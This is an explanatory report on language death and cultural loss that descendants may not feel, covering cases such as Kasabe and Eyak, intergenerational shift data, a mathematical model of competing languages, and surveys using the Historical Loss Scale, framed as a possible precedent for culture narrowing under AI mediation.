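# Language and cultural loss that descendants do not feel, and what it suggests about AI-mediated culture

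## Language death, assimilation and the idea of an unfelt loss

A language dies when it has no native speakers left. Its speakers usually have living descendants, who speak another language and may not think they have lost anything. Linguists, philosophers and the descendants themselves disagree about whether the descendants have lost something, and about whether a loss matters if they never feel it.

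During fieldwork in the Adamawa region of Cameroon in 1994 and 1995, the linguist Connell found a single speaker of Kasabe, a man named Bogon, who knew of no others. *Kasabe (Luo)*, Connell's short obituary for the language, reports that when he returned in November 1996 to collect more data, he learned that Bogon had died on 5 November 1995. Bogon's sister could reportedly understand Kasabe but not speak it, and none of his children or grandchildren knew it. Mvop, the variety of Mambila spoken in the surrounding villages, had replaced it (Connell 1997, *Moribund Languages of the Nigeria-Cameroon Borderland*). The change had taken a long time. Bogon was reputedly well over a hundred years old, and local explanations usually trace the loss to the nineteenth-century Fulani jihad, whose armies enslaved or killed many of the people in the area and scattered the rest.

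Connell's obituary does not describe how the grandchildren felt about this. His work on Njerep, a closely related language nearby, gives some idea of daily life at this stage. In January 1997 he took a census of the Njerep hamlet and counted 192 people, almost half of them from a recent immigrant population. Four listed Njerep as a language of the home. Those who knew it, and their children, all named Mvop as the language they used every day, both at home and outside it. The younger ones who had been to school also knew some French. Speakers still used Njerep to tell jokes and to keep other people from understanding them.

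### The terms

Both cases result from language shift, in which a community comes to use another language in place of its own, usually over a few generations. Shift happens when intergenerational transmission fails and parents and elders no longer pass the language to children in ordinary life. It does not always end in language death. A family that emigrates and raises its children in the language of the new country has shifted, but others still speak the old language, whereas Kasabe had no other community of speakers.

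Last speakers and descendants may feel very differently about the loss of a language. Last speakers are those who still know the language after children have stopped learning it, and descendants are people born into the group afterwards, who never knew it. Bogon was a last speaker, and his grandchildren are descendants.

A dormant language, like an extinct one, has no native speakers, but a living community still treats it as a mark of identity and may relearn it. Ethnologue, an annual catalogue of the world's languages published by the Christian organisation SIL Global, uses "extinct" only for a language that no existing community claims as part of its heritage, according to its *FAQs (Frequently Asked Questions)*. The label can change, as it did for Eyak, from the Gulf of Alaska. When Marie Smith Jones, its last native speaker, died in 2008, the linguist Michael Krauss told the press that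 the language had become extinct, as the Los Angeles Times' *Last Eyak worked to preserve native language* records. Mitrokostas's *Bringing Eyak Back* describes a new generation of Eyak people learning the language and gives its technical status as dormant. Guató, in the Brazilian Pantanal, reached the same point when its last native speaker, Vicente Manoel da Silva, died on 4 August 2026. He had spent his last years teaching the language to linguists and village teachers, and a local indigenous school is trying to make it a regular subject, according to Correio do Estado's *Último falante nativo do 'idioma do Pantanal', seu Vicente falece*.

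Assimilation is broader than any of these, since it covers any case in which one group adopts the language and customs of a dominant group, whether by force, under pressure or by choice. EBSCO's *Endangered Language* names both colonial imposition and voluntary assimilation among the causes of endangerment, but many cases fall between the two. Under pressure from prejudice and violence in the mid-twentieth century, many Guató stopped declaring themselves as Guató. The Somyewe, a community of blacksmiths whom Connell also studied, are harder to classify. Somyewe smiths once made the ten hoes that a bridegroom in the region owed his wife's family. Imported hoes took away their trade, the custom faded, and the smiths' children grew up speaking a neighbouring variety of Mambila, apparently without anyone ordering them to.

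### Loss, regret and harm

Writers on language death often conflate whether something valuable was lost, whether anyone regrets the loss, and whether anyone was harmed, but answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Kasabe and its relatives matter to the history of the whole Mambila group because data from them gave Connell strong evidence that Mambila once had a system of suffixes, which survives in its better-known dialects only as differences of tone. So the death of Kasabe was a loss to historical linguists, whether or not it was one to the family. Ethnologue's *Endangered Languages* describes language death as a loss to the community of former speakers, to scholars and to the heritage of humanity as a whole. The linguist Good (2017) is more careful in *Threatened languages and how people relate to them*, writing that a language's death can be a significant loss for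 communities that see the language as a key part of their heritage. That condition leaves open what to say about grandchildren who do not see it that way.

Whether people regret losing a language is an empirical question, and there are many recorded cases of regret. In Cultural Survival's *The Last Survivors*, Marie Smith Jones said of being the last Eyak speaker, "I tell you, it hurts," but she knew the language that was being lost. Descendants have expressed regret too. TRT World's *Last Yamana language speaker Cristina Calderon dies in Chile* reported that when Cristina Calderón, the last speaker of the Yagan people's language in southern Chile, died in 2022, her daughter Lidia González said an important part of their people's cultural memory had gone with her. Such cases show that descendants can miss a language they never spoke, but not how many do. Journalists covering a last speaker's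 death naturally quote grieving relatives and are unlikely to quote those who never thought about the language.

An unfelt loss is the absence of something that earlier generations had and valued but that their descendants do not regret lacking. Many such losses probably involve languages that Ethnologue classes as extinct, meaning that nobody identifies with them any longer. The category is an imperfect guide, because conquest or disease sometimes left no community to identify with a language, and because people can identify with a dormant language without much minding that they cannot speak it.

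Harm is the hardest of the three questions because the answer depends on what counts as harm. On the comparative account, an event harms people only if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Applying this to one of Bogon's grandchildren requires describing the life the grandchild would have had if Kasabe had survived, and judging whether that life would have been better and whether the same grandchild would have existed at all.

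Regret is not a reliable sign that something valuable has been lost. On most views, a woman whose relatives cheat her out of an inheritance she never hears about has been harmed, though she regrets nothing. Someone can also bitterly regret the end of a cruel custom, and the regret does not make the custom valuable. A philosopher may hold that the death of a language is a loss even though it is not bad for any particular person. Philosophers call this kind of value impersonal.

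### How many languages, and how fast

The newest global count, the 29th edition of Ethnologue (2026), lists 7,170 living languages. "Living" includes languages that no one speaks as a first language any more, as long as a community still associates the language with its identity, according to Our World in Data's *Living languages* (2026). UNESCO's World Atlas of Languages, which draws on national governments, universities and language communities, counts 8,324 spoken or signed languages, of which around 7,000 are still in use, according to the United Nations' *Youth voices on multilingual education* (2026). The totals differ because the cataloguers draw the line between language and dialect in different places and count different categories, and Linguasphere (2026) concludes that nobody can know the exact number.

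The total is also a poor measure of loss. It rose by eleven between Ethnologue's 28th and 29th editions, even though languages were still dying. Ethnologue's *Welcome to the 26th edition* explains that the number changes as knowledge of the world's languages improves. It also changes when the editors redefine a category. The total rose from 6,909 in the 16th edition to 7,106 in the 17th, and 188 of the additional 197 were dormant languages that the editors had previously counted as extinct.

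Ethnologue's editors judge whether a language is endangered mainly by whether parents still pass it on. They place each language on the Expanded Graded Intergenerational Disruption Scale, which runs from international use down to extinction. In the 28th edition they classed 3,171 of 7,159 languages as endangered. Al Jazeera's *Where are the most endangered languages in the world?* (2026) gives 3,193 out of the same total, and either way the share is about 44 percent. According to the University of Amsterdam's *More than half of now living languages endangered* (2018), the linguist Frank Seifart and his colleagues combined Ethnologue with two other databases and found that more than half of the world's languages were endangered. They also found that around 600 were nearly extinct, spoken only by grandparents and only occasionally.

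Forecasts vary much more than counts. The United Nations page says that a language disappears every two weeks. Modern Ghana's *The last word* reports that more measured studies put the rate at one every three months, and that UNESCO expects half of all languages could vanish by 2100 if nothing is done. These figures are inconsistent. Losing one language every two weeks would mean losing roughly 1,900 by 2100, or 27 percent of Ethnologue's total, while losing one every three months would mean losing about 300, or 4 percent. Losing half by 2100 would take almost one a week.

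The claim that a language dies every two weeks is doubtful even as a description of the recent past. Ethnologue's 28th edition lists 337 dormant and 454 extinct languages, 791 in all, and the extinct ones go back over the past few centuries. At 26 a year, that many languages would die in about thirty years. The real rate may have been much lower, or a great many languages may have died without being catalogued, but one every three months looks closer to the documented record.

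UNESCO's warning is compatible with today's low rate of language death, because a language dies most of a lifetime after children stop learning it. A language that no child learns after 2026 will still have native speakers in the 2090s, if today's youngest speakers live into their seventies. How high the rate will be later depends mostly on what parents do. The 27th edition of Ethnologue classed 1,008 languages, 14 percent of the total, as "dying", meaning that people of child-bearing age can no longer pass them on. Another 2,162, or 30 percent, were "in trouble", meaning that transmission was breaking down but parents could still speak the language to their children if they chose to. A forecast that counts only the dying languages as lost will predict a loss of about 14 percent, and one that also counts those in trouble will predict 44 percent. A forecast of half requires a higher starting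 count, like Seifart's, or the assumption that some languages now in good health will also die.

The linguist David Crystal wrote in 2000 that half of the world's languages were in danger of dying. The first page of his book describes the death of one language, Kasabe: "On 4 November 1995 Kasabe existed; on 5 November it did not." The review *Language death* (2001) includes both the estimate and the quotation. In 2017, Good reported that some experts expected half of the world's languages to disappear within a century. Too little time has passed to tell whether these expectations were right.

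*The collapse of the 'Tower of Babel'* (Criado, 2026) reports a study in *Science* that places the peak of linguistic diversity between 1,000 and 3,000 years ago, when there were roughly ten times as many languages as today. If that is roughly right, most people now alive probably have ancestors who gave up a language that nobody can name. Hardly anyone mourns those languages, and it is hard to see how anyone could.

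### The argument in four steps

Some people concerned about artificial intelligence see a precedent in this history. More and more cultural material is AI-mediated, meaning that AI systems write, translate, select or teach it. They worry that culture could narrow as a result, and that people who grow up in the narrower culture would not notice.

1. A group loses a practice that is valuable. *How a language stops being passed on* traces how this happens and whether the group had a choice.
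2. Later generations do not miss it. This is an empirical claim, and the survey evidence comes in *Whether descendants miss what was lost*. *Why a loss can go unnoticed by those born after it* looks at what could explain the lack of regret.
3. Their contentment does not show that nothing bad happened. Philosophers dispute this step more than any other. *The case that no one is harmed* gives the strongest reasons against it, *Whether descendants can be harmed by a loss they do not feel* takes up the replies, and *Harm to last speakers, ancestors and the group, and loss without a victim* looks for the badness somewhere other than in the descendants' lives.
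4. Culture under AI mediation could follow the same course. *What has been measured about culture under AI mediation* covers the evidence for homogenization, a measured fall in the variety of expression, opinion or practice. *Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails* asks whether language loss is a fair model for it.

Step 3 is weaker than it may look. It shows only that contentment is not proof that all is well, and someone can accept that and still want a positive reason to think that something bad happened. Without one, any change that people are happy with would be equally suspect, including the end of customs that everyone is right to be rid of. Step 4 needs separate support because it is a claim about the future based on a resemblance. A reader could accept everything linguists have found about Kasabe and still reply that people who read machine-written prose in their own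 language have not given up a language.

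## How a language stops being passed on

Many languages have died without anyone deciding that they should. Their speakers came into regular contact with speakers of another language, learned it because they needed it, and eventually began using it with their own children. *On explaining language shift* (Maitz, 2011) follows the linguist Uriel Weinreich in treating shift as a change of habit. Adults can change which language they usually speak without forgetting the old one, so the people who end up without it are mostly their children and grandchildren.

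### From two languages to one

Two languages can be in contact without speakers shifting from one to the other. Galician, the Romance language of north-west Spain, began its lasting decline around 1900, long after Castilian Spanish had become the language of the country's ruling elite. Seoane and Mira (2017), in *Modeling the life and death of competing languages*, infer from this timing that most Galician speakers had little contact with Spanish until the late nineteenth century, when contact increased, especially in the cities.

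Shift usually also requires a difference in status, meaning that speakers of one language get better work, schooling or social standing. In *Peasant men can't get wives*, Gal studied a community in Austria where people spoke both Hungarian and German. Hungarian had come to stand for peasant life, and German for newly available wage work. Young women had moved further towards speaking only German than young men or older people, and Gal connected this with their views of the two ways of life and their changing marriage choices. The women could have given up Hungarian without disliking it, simply by turning down farm work and farmers.

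People then use the old language in fewer settings. They tend to give it up first in offices, schools and paid work, because they deal with outsiders there, and to keep it longer at home and among friends. When Connell studied Njerep, its speakers used it for little more than jokes and secrets. With each lost setting, children hear the language from fewer people and have fewer uses for it.

*Arabic as a home language in Sweden*, a study of Arabic-speaking parents, reports that researchers generally see talk between parents and young children as the pivotal factor in whether a minority language is passed on. Parents at this stage are usually bilingual and could use either language, but they may never feel that they are choosing between them. A mother might speak the old language to her own parents and the new one to her toddler, then stop using the old one with her children altogether once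 the eldest starts school and answers her in the school's language. *When Learning a Second Language Means Losing the First* (Wong Fillmore, 1991) draws on a nationwide American study of language-minority children to argue that the timing and conditions of a child's first contact with English can profoundly affect whether the child keeps the home language.

Children in such families often learn some of the old language. The linguist Nancy Dorian met many of them on the east coast of Sutherland, in the Scottish Highlands, where the Gaelic-speaking fisherfolk of Embo, Golspie and Brora had their own local dialects. Fishing declined between the world wars, which left dialects like these headed for extinction, according to Oxford University Press's blog. Scholars had not expected Dorian to find more than 200 Gaelic speakers there in the 1960s. According to *Nancy Dorian's "Greatest Hits"*, dialect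 researchers had traditionally looked for fluent old men who had never moved away, but Dorian included younger and less fluent people. She called the least fluent semi-speakers. They spoke mainly English, which heavily influenced their limited Gaelic.

A semi-speaker can hold a limited conversation but does not usually use the language regularly, and so is unlikely to raise a child in it. Others understand nearly everything but do not speak the language, as was reportedly the case with Bogon's sister and Kasabe. People whom linguists call rememberers know less still. They have words, phrases or whole memorised texts but cannot make new sentences. Even the last fluent speakers may lose vocabulary and grammar once they have nobody to talk to. A community can therefore include many people who know some of a language long after the last child has learned it fully.

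### What each generation keeps

Immigrant families in the United States provide the best measurements of how quickly families stop passing on a language, because researchers can sort people by how many generations ago their ancestors arrived. In his testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Evolution of Language Competencies, Preferences and Use Among Immigrants*, Rumbaut (2007) reported a 2004 survey of 4,780 adults aged 20 to 40 in greater Los Angeles. Interviewers asked respondents whether they grew up with a language other than English at home, how well they spoke it, and which language they now preferred to use at home.

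| Respondent | Grew up with another language at home | Speaks it very well | Prefers English at home | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant, arrived at 13 or older | 97.4% | 86.9% | 17.7% | 256 |
| Immigrant, arrived as a child of 12 or younger | 92.9% | 46.6% | 60.7% | 1,491 |
| US-born, two foreign-born parents | 83.5% | 36.1% | 73.4% | 1,390 |
| US-born, one foreign-born parent | 46.5% | 17.3% | 92.5% | 428 |
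| US-born parents, three or four foreign-born grandparents | 34.3% | 11.9% | 97.0% | 67 |
| US-born parents, one or two foreign-born grandparents | 18.7% | 3.1% | 98.3% | 289 |
| All grandparents US-born | 10.4% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 859 |

Whom immigrants marry makes a large difference. Respondents with one foreign-born parent were little more than half as likely to have grown up with another language as those with two. The bottom row is a poor guide to immigrant families because it includes African Americans, most of whose ancestors were brought to North America by force in the slave trade.

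Rumbaut, Massey and Bean avoided that problem in *Linguistic life expectancies* (2006) by analyzing people of Mexican origin separately. They merged the Los Angeles survey with one from San Diego, for 5,703 respondents in all, and borrowed the method demographers use to calculate life expectancy. They counted a language as dead for any respondent who could not speak it very well. Among US-born Mexican Americans with one foreign-born parent, 35 percent still spoke Spanish very well, compared with 17 percent of those with three or four foreign-born grandparents, 7 percent of those with one or two, and 5 percent of the fourth generation. On this test, Spanish lasted an average of 3.08 generations among Mexicans, or 1.96 if a language counted as dead once a respondent preferred English at home. The languages of Filipino immigrants, who come from a country where English is widely spoken, lasted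 about 1.6 and 1.3 generations on the same two tests.

The first test gives no credit to someone who can chat comfortably with a grandparent but makes mistakes. *Latinos' Views of and Experiences With the Spanish Language* (Mora and Lopez, 2023) used a looser one, a national survey in August 2022 that asked 3,029 Latino adults whether they could carry on a conversation in Spanish at least pretty well. Of those born abroad or in Puerto Rico, 93 percent said they could, compared with 69 percent of the second generation and 34 percent of the third and later generations. Only 14 percent of that last group said they could do it very well. So up to a third of the grandchildren and later descendants keep some useful Spanish, although few keep all of it.

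Both surveys compare different people at one moment. The fourth-generation adults in Los Angeles descend from immigrants who arrived long ago and whose children faced schools that stigmatised Spanish, so, as Rumbaut acknowledges, the great-grandchildren of recent immigrants may not follow the same pattern. Older data give some evidence that the pattern is stable, at least for Spanish. In 1973 the sociologist David López surveyed 1,129 Mexican-origin couples in Los Angeles. Among the women, 84 percent of the first generation used only Spanish at home, and 84 percent of the third generation used only English. Lutz, Logan and colleagues compared the home languages of second- and third-generation children in the 1990 census with those of European immigrants' descendants in 1940 and 1970. Asian families were switching to English at about the same pace as the Europeans had, and Spanish-speaking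 families were switching more slowly.

Another study began in 1992 with schoolchildren of immigrant families in San Diego and South Florida, most of them 14 or 15 years old, who were interviewed again three and ten years later. Rumbaut analysed the 3,071 whose families came from non-English-speaking countries and found that their command of their parents' language did not fade. At the start, 33 percent said they spoke it very well, and 46 percent did in their mid-twenties. Some of the rise may be greater confidence, since people rated themselves, but either way little of the loss happened within a single life.

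Of people born in the United States to two immigrant parents, 96 percent had lived as teenagers in homes where the family spoke a foreign language. By their mid-twenties, only 4 percent used mainly that language with a spouse or partner, 22 percent used both languages equally, and 74 percent used only English. Many of them could have spoken to their children in the language they grew up with, but children mostly hear the language their parents speak to each other at home.

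These figures probably describe an unusually fast shift. Rumbaut cites a comparison of 35 countries by the sociologist Stanley Lieberson and his colleagues in which no other country came close to the American rate. The families' motives also differ from those of Bogon's families, because a Mexican American who raises children in English has no reason to think that Spanish will die.

### Many reasonable choices

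Parents have practical reasons to choose the dominant language. A child who speaks English well has access to better schools and jobs, while the old language can bring little benefit. After controlling for education and other factors, López found that keeping Spanish seemed to give immigrants some occupational advantage, but later generations none.

Children can learn two languages, so I think the benefits of English cannot by themselves justify dropping Spanish. But raising a fluent bilingual in America takes effort that raising an English speaker does not. Parents have to keep using a language even as the child answers in it less and less, often with no help from the school. *Factors predicting secondary school language course enrollment and performance* lists the lack of sustained teaching in heritage languages among the main obstacles that American families face. A parent who gives up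 under these conditions may be making a mistake, but it is an understandable one, and the phonetician Peter Ladefoged defended parents' right to make the choice, as *The case that no one is harmed* discusses.

Families' separate choices can together end a language. Suppose a valley has a hundred families who speak a small language and also know the national one. When the first family stops speaking the small language to its children, the other 99 lose almost nothing, but their children will have slightly fewer playmates and, later, possible spouses who speak it. Each family that stops gives the rest a little less reason to continue. When only ten families are left, their children will have hardly anyone else to speak it with. Every family might have preferred that all hundred continue, yet each might have made a sensible choice given what the others were doing, and no single family could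 have saved the language by holding out.

Parents who choose not to pass on a language also keep it themselves. A bilingual mother who raises her children in the national language can still talk to her own parents, follow the old songs and understand the jokes. Her children cannot, and they had little say. Teenagers' own preferences matter too. In the study of immigrants' children, 81 percent of those born in the United States to two immigrant parents already preferred English at 14 or 15, and 93 percent did three years later. (The figure of 98 percent for their mid-twenties, which Rumbaut presents as a continuation of the trend, also counts people who liked both languages equally.) By that age, though, the children were choosing between languages they had already learned to different degrees. The grandchildren have even less choice, since most of them never learn enough of the old language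 to prefer it.

### Schools that separated children from speakers

Some governments have deliberately stopped languages from being passed on. Canada and the United States did it largely through boarding schools for indigenous children, which Canadians call residential schools. The American army officer Richard Henry Pratt opened the Carlisle Indian Industrial School in Pennsylvania in 1879, and later described his aim as "Kill the Indian in him, and save the man." Carlisle became the model for a network of federal schools. In Canada the government paid churches to run most of the schools, and from 1920 the law allowed officials to compel children to attend. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission estimated that at least 150,000 children attended them.

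These schools interrupted transmission twice. First, officials took children away from the adults who spoke the language, often for ten months a year, at the age when the children would have learned to speak it fully. Staff commonly forbade them to use it even among themselves and punished those who did. Second, when the pupils became parents, some no longer spoke the language well enough to pass it on. Others could have passed it on but did not, because they had learned to associate it with shame or beatings, or wanted to spare their children the same treatment. So a community could still be full of fluent grandparents after the parents' generation had stopped passing the language on. *Whether descendants can be harmed by a loss they do not feel* considers what the schools did to later generations.

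Separation probably did more than punishment to stop languages being passed on. Teachers in nineteenth-century Wales hung a piece of wood, the Welsh Not, around the necks of children they caught speaking Welsh. But these were day schools, and the children went home in the afternoon to parents who spoke Welsh. In the 2021 census about 538,000 people in Wales, or 18 percent, said they could speak the language. The comparison is very rough, because Welsh had a printed literature and many more speakers than most indigenous North American languages. Boarding schools did not always succeed either. Many Navajo children went to them, yet Rumbaut notes that relatively isolated groups such as the Navajo changed language much more slowly than immigrants did.

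Some shifts between African languages look like a series of private decisions, though it would be too simple to call all of them free. The Mukogodo of northern Kenya, who lived by foraging and keeping bees, spoke a Cushitic language called Yaaku. In the early twentieth century they took up herding and gave up Yaaku for the language of their Maasai-speaking neighbours. Marriage also contributed, because families began to expect livestock instead of beehives when a daughter married, and the people with livestock spoke Maasai. As with the Somyewe smiths and their hoes, the community gave up its language as its way of life changed.

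Swahili has spread in Tanzania through a mixture of policy and convenience. Julius Nyerere's government made it the language of primary schools in 1967 to unite a country with more than a hundred languages. Officials did not take children from their homes, but children could not be taught in Sukuma or Chaga at school. Couples from different groups who met in a town often had only Swahili in common, so they raised their children in it.

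Other cases began in violence. Kasabe's decline reportedly started with the Fulani jihad. By the time Bogon's children were growing up, there may have been nothing to gain by teaching them Kasabe. Their parents would then have been choosing freely among the options the war had left them. The same could largely be said of a former boarding school pupil who speaks English to her baby. So a shift can be forced in one generation and chosen in the next, and the records usually preserve the later part better.

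### A model of two competing languages

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, built a very simple model of this process, in which everyone speaks exactly one of two languages, X or Y, and anyone can meet anyone else. Let x be the share of people who speak X, so that 1−x is the share who speak Y. Let s, a number between 0 and 1, be the relative status of X, so that 1−s is the status of Y.

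In a given unit of time, a speaker of Y switches to X with probability c·x^a·s, and a speaker of X switches to Y with probability c·(1−x)^a·(1−s), where x is the share of people who speak X and s is X's relative status. A language attracts more people when it has more speakers or higher status. The constant c sets the speed of switching, and the exponent a sets how strongly the share of speakers affects it. *Dynamics of two languages competing on a network* (2021) explains that when a is above 1, people resist switching more than they would in the neutral case, a = 1.

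The share of X speakers grows by the number of people who join and falls by the number who leave:

dx/dt = (1−x)·c·x^a·s − x·c·(1−x)^a·(1−s)

which rearranges to

dx/dt = c·x(1−x)·[s·x^(a−1) − (1−s)·(1−x)^(a−1)]

The sign of the square bracket decides whether X grows or shrinks. There are three points at which nothing changes. At x = 0 nobody speaks X, at x = 1 everybody does, and in between there is a balance where the bracket is zero:

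x/(1−x) = [(1−s)/s]^(1/(a−1))

If a is above 1, the balance is unstable. A share slightly off it keeps moving further away until everyone speaks the same language. *Hierarchy of Scales in Language Dynamics* (2015) points out that the starting share then decides which language dies.

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records of declining languages in 42 regions of Peru, Scotland, Wales, Bolivia, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. They estimated *a* separately for each region and found an average of 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. They had not expected *a* to be so similar across cultures.

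For a language with a status of 0.4 and a = 1.31, the status ratio (1−s)/s is 1.5 and the power 1/(a−1) is about 3.23, so x/(1−x) is about 3.7 and x is 0.787. The language survives only if more than about 79 percent of people speak it. If it starts with half the population, the bracket is (0.4 − 0.6) × 0.5^0.31, or about −0.16, and the language starts losing speakers at once, at a rate of 0.04c. Each loss then makes the remaining speakers more likely to switch, as in the valley of a hundred families. When the share has fallen from 50 to 40 percent, each remaining speaker is 27 percent more likely to switch, because there are now more people to talk to in the other language.

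Small changes in status have a large effect on the threshold. Raising s from 0.40 to 0.45 lowers it from 79 to 66 percent. The threshold is also very sensitive to a, which the data do not determine precisely. It is 67 percent when a is one standard deviation above its average, at 1.56, and over 99 percent when a is one standard deviation below, at 1.06. The figure of 79 percent therefore illustrates how the model works and should not guide policy for a real language.

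The fit to data is also weaker evidence than it looks. Abrams and Strogatz estimated four quantities for each curve (c, s, a and the starting share), and it is not hard to match a smooth decline with four adjustable numbers. Some of the data were indirect. They reconstructed the decline of Quechua in Huánuco, Peru, partly from the share of Catholic masses offered in the language. They had no separate measure of status and inferred it from the speed and shape of the decline, so it would be circular to cite the fitted value of s as proof that low status caused the decline. Because they looked only at endangered languages, they could not show how often a low-status language survives.

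The model also has difficulty explaining how shifts begin. With a at 1.31, a language that only 1 percent of people speak can spread only if its status is above about 0.81. Colonial languages often started with a handful of speakers, so on this model they needed a very large advantage in status to begin spreading. They may have had one, since colonisers controlled land, courts and wages, but the model would then be using "status" to represent conquest.

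### What the model omits and what later models change

Abrams and Strogatz's original model has no bilingual speakers, which is a strange omission given that almost every shift passes through a bilingual generation. They acknowledged that bilingual societies exist, but argued that until recently most consisted of separate monolingual populations with little contact.

They also left out policy, except in an extension where a government raises a language's status as its share of speakers falls. With that feedback, the model has a stable state in which both languages survive. They gave French in Quebec as an example of decline slowed by legislation, education and advertising. The model also leaves out identity, so nobody in it keeps a language because their grandmother spoke it. A language with no speakers attracts nobody, so the model can't represent a revival like the one Eyak learners are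 attempting. Nor does it include boarding schools, which directly reduced the number of speakers in the next generation by taking children away, whatever the language's status among adults.

In *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics*, Mira and Paredes added bilingual speakers to the original model. Some people who take up a new language keep the old one, in a proportion set by a number k between 0 and 1. Mira and Paredes interpret k as the similarity between the two languages, reasoning that Galician and Spanish are easier to keep together than, say, Quechua and Spanish. The model reduces to the original when k is zero. If k is high enough and the languages are not too unequal in status, both can persist alongside a lasting bilingual group.

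When they fitted this to Galicia, they got a k of 0.80 and a status of 0.26 for Galician. Seoane and Mira later fitted data on different age groups from a 2008 survey and got a k of 0.71 and a status of 0.46, which is close to parity. They concluded that stable coexistence was possible. But the two fits gave very different values for status, and Seoane and Mira themselves warn that surveys of Galician changed their methods between editions and relied on people rating their own use. They also counted as bilingual everyone who spoke mostly Galician, mostly Spanish or both equally, a group that includes people who may barely use one language with their children.

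Whether bilinguals help a language survive depends on what the modeller assumes about them. Seoane and Mira contrast their own approach with a model by Minett and Wang, in which people cannot switch directly from one language to the other, only monolinguals attract new speakers, and one language always dies eventually. Heinsalu, Patriarca and Léonard propose an intermediate model, in which both languages can last if people see bilinguals as real speakers of the other language and if bilinguals rarely go back to speaking only one. American immigrant families do not meet the second condition. Their children are often bilingual, but most speak English in the homes they set up, so the bilingual group survives only as long as new immigrants keep arriving.

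Geography can also change the outcome. In simulations by Patriarca and Heinsalu, a language with a status of 0.45 won out over a rival at 0.55 when its speakers started close together in a small area, and died out when they started more spread out. Physical barriers such as mountains let both languages survive by keeping their speakers apart. Social networks can have a similar effect. If most people are only a few acquaintances apart, adding bilinguals to the model can speed up extinction, while tightly knit communities with few links between them can each keep their own language. The survival of languages in separate communities fits the Navajo, and Galician before its speakers moved to the cities. In many of these models, a language is better protected when its speakers have less to do with the people who offer better jobs, which is an unpleasant trade-off for a parent in a small community.

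## Whether descendants miss what was lost

Researchers have systematically asked descendants in only a few places whether they miss a lost language. The best evidence comes from American Indians, Native Hawaiians and other indigenous peoples of North America, many of whom say they often think about what their people lost. The descendants of immigrants seem to feel less regret, as do the Irish, many of whom value a language they seldom speak. There is hardly any evidence about people who have stopped identifying with the group that lost the language.

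### The Historical Loss Scale

The sociologist Les Whitbeck and his colleagues published the Historical Loss Scale in 2004 to measure how often American Indians think about what their people have lost since Europeans arrived. They held focus groups with elders on two reservations in the upper Midwest, wrote questions based on what they heard, and revised them after elders and tribal advisory boards commented. *The Historical Loss Scale* (Armenta, Whitbeck and Habecker, 2016) reprints the questionnaire. The interviewer begins by saying that "our people have experienced many losses" since contact with whites, then asks how often the respondent thinks about each of 12 losses.

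Four of the 12 losses concern culture: land, language, traditional spiritual ways, and culture in general. Two concern people lost to alcoholism and early death, and two concern children losing respect for elders and for traditional ways. The other four concern mistreatment: family ties broken by boarding schools, families moved off the reservation by government relocation, self-respect lost through poor treatment by officials, and trust in whites lost through broken treaties.

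Respondents choose one of six answers: several times a day, daily, weekly, monthly, yearly or only at special times, and never. On the original form "several times a day" is 1 and "never" is 6, but researchers usually reverse the numbers before averaging so that a high score means frequent thoughts. Some papers number the reversed answers from 1 to 6, which makes a mean of 3 "monthly", and others number them from 0 to 5, which makes it "weekly".

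The first sample was 143 parents of children aged 10 to 12, 111 of them women, on two American reservations and two Canadian reserves. According to *Measuring the Burden of Historical Trauma*, a summary by IREACH, a health research institute at Washington State University, a third of the parents thought about the loss of their language at least daily, and more than half at least weekly. They thought about the loss of their culture and spirituality about as often. Almost a quarter thought about broken treaties at least daily. About three-quarters thought about lost land at least once a year, and the rest never did.

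Whitbeck's group also wrote a questionnaire on how often thoughts of these losses cause sadness, anger, shame, loss of sleep and eight other reactions. Fewer than 20 percent of the parents said they never felt sad or angry about the losses, and more than 10 percent said they often did.

### Later samples

Armenta and colleagues followed adolescents from a single cultural group on or near seven reservations and reserves. They tried to contact the family of every tribally enrolled child aged 10 to 12, and 79 percent of the families they reached agreed to take part. The children answered a ten-item version of the scale, which omitted the two items about children's lack of respect, at four interviews between the ages of about 12 and 17.

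Their mean scores ranged from 1.11 to 1.26. The paper describes the answers as running from 1 to 6, but on that scale a mean of 1.11 would require nearly everyone to answer "never", and the standard deviation could not be as high as the reported 1.29. The figures make sense only if "never" counted as 0. In that case, the average adolescent thought about these losses slightly more than once a year, and this barely changed between ages 12 and 17.

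An average like this can hide large differences between children. In a 2009 study of 459 children aged 11 to 13 from the same communities as the first sample, Whitbeck and his colleagues found that about a fifth thought about historical losses every day. Some did so more often than their parents, although more children than adults said they never did.

Other researchers have since used the scale with other peoples. Antonio, Keaulana and colleagues (2024), in *A psychometric analysis of the adapted historical loss scale*, surveyed 491 Native Hawaiian adults living on homesteads, land the government reserves for people with enough Hawaiian ancestry. With community leaders, they cut the scale to eight items and reworded some of them. Rogers-LaVanne, Bader and colleagues (2023), in *Association between gene methylation and experiences of historical trauma*, gave all 12 items to Alaska Native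 volunteers on the Kenai Peninsula and in Southeast Alaska.

The lowest adult scores came from a reservation in the American Southwest. Magarati, Chambers and colleagues (2022) surveyed 254 adults there who had recently binged on alcohol or drugs (*Predictors of STD Screening From the Indigenist Stress-Coping Model Among Native Adults*). The mean score was 1.41 on a scale from 0 to 5, between "yearly" and "monthly". The paper describes people scoring below 3 as thinking about the losses never or about once a year, but that range also includes people who thought about them monthly. About 17 percent scored 3 or more, meaning they thought about the losses at least weekly on average.

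The highest scores came from an online panel of 877 people across the United States, surveyed in November 2020 by Wood, Helm and John-Henderson (2025) for *U.S. politics as a reminder of historical losses in American Indian Adults*. The mean total was 44.40 out of a possible 72, or 3.7 per item, between "monthly" and "weekly". The paper states that high scores mean frequent thoughts. Even if someone had forgotten to reverse the numbers, the corrected mean would be 3.3, still between monthly and weekly.

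The table converts all these means to a scale where 1 is never, 2 yearly, 3 monthly, 4 weekly, 5 daily and 6 several times a day.

| Sample | People | Items | Mean as published | Mean from 1 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adolescents of about 17, upper Midwest and Canada (Armenta and colleagues) | 569 | 10 | 1.26, from 0 to 5 | 2.3 |
| Adults with recent binge substance use, Southwest (Magarati and colleagues) | 254 | 10 | 1.41, from 0 to 5 | 2.4 |
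| Native Hawaiian homestead residents (Antonio and colleagues) | 491 | 7 of the 8 asked | 3.0, from 1 to 6 | 3.0 |
| Alaska Native adults, Kenai Peninsula and Southeast (Rogers-LaVanne and colleagues) | 117 | 12 | Totals of 36.15 and 39.16 | 3.0 and 3.3 |
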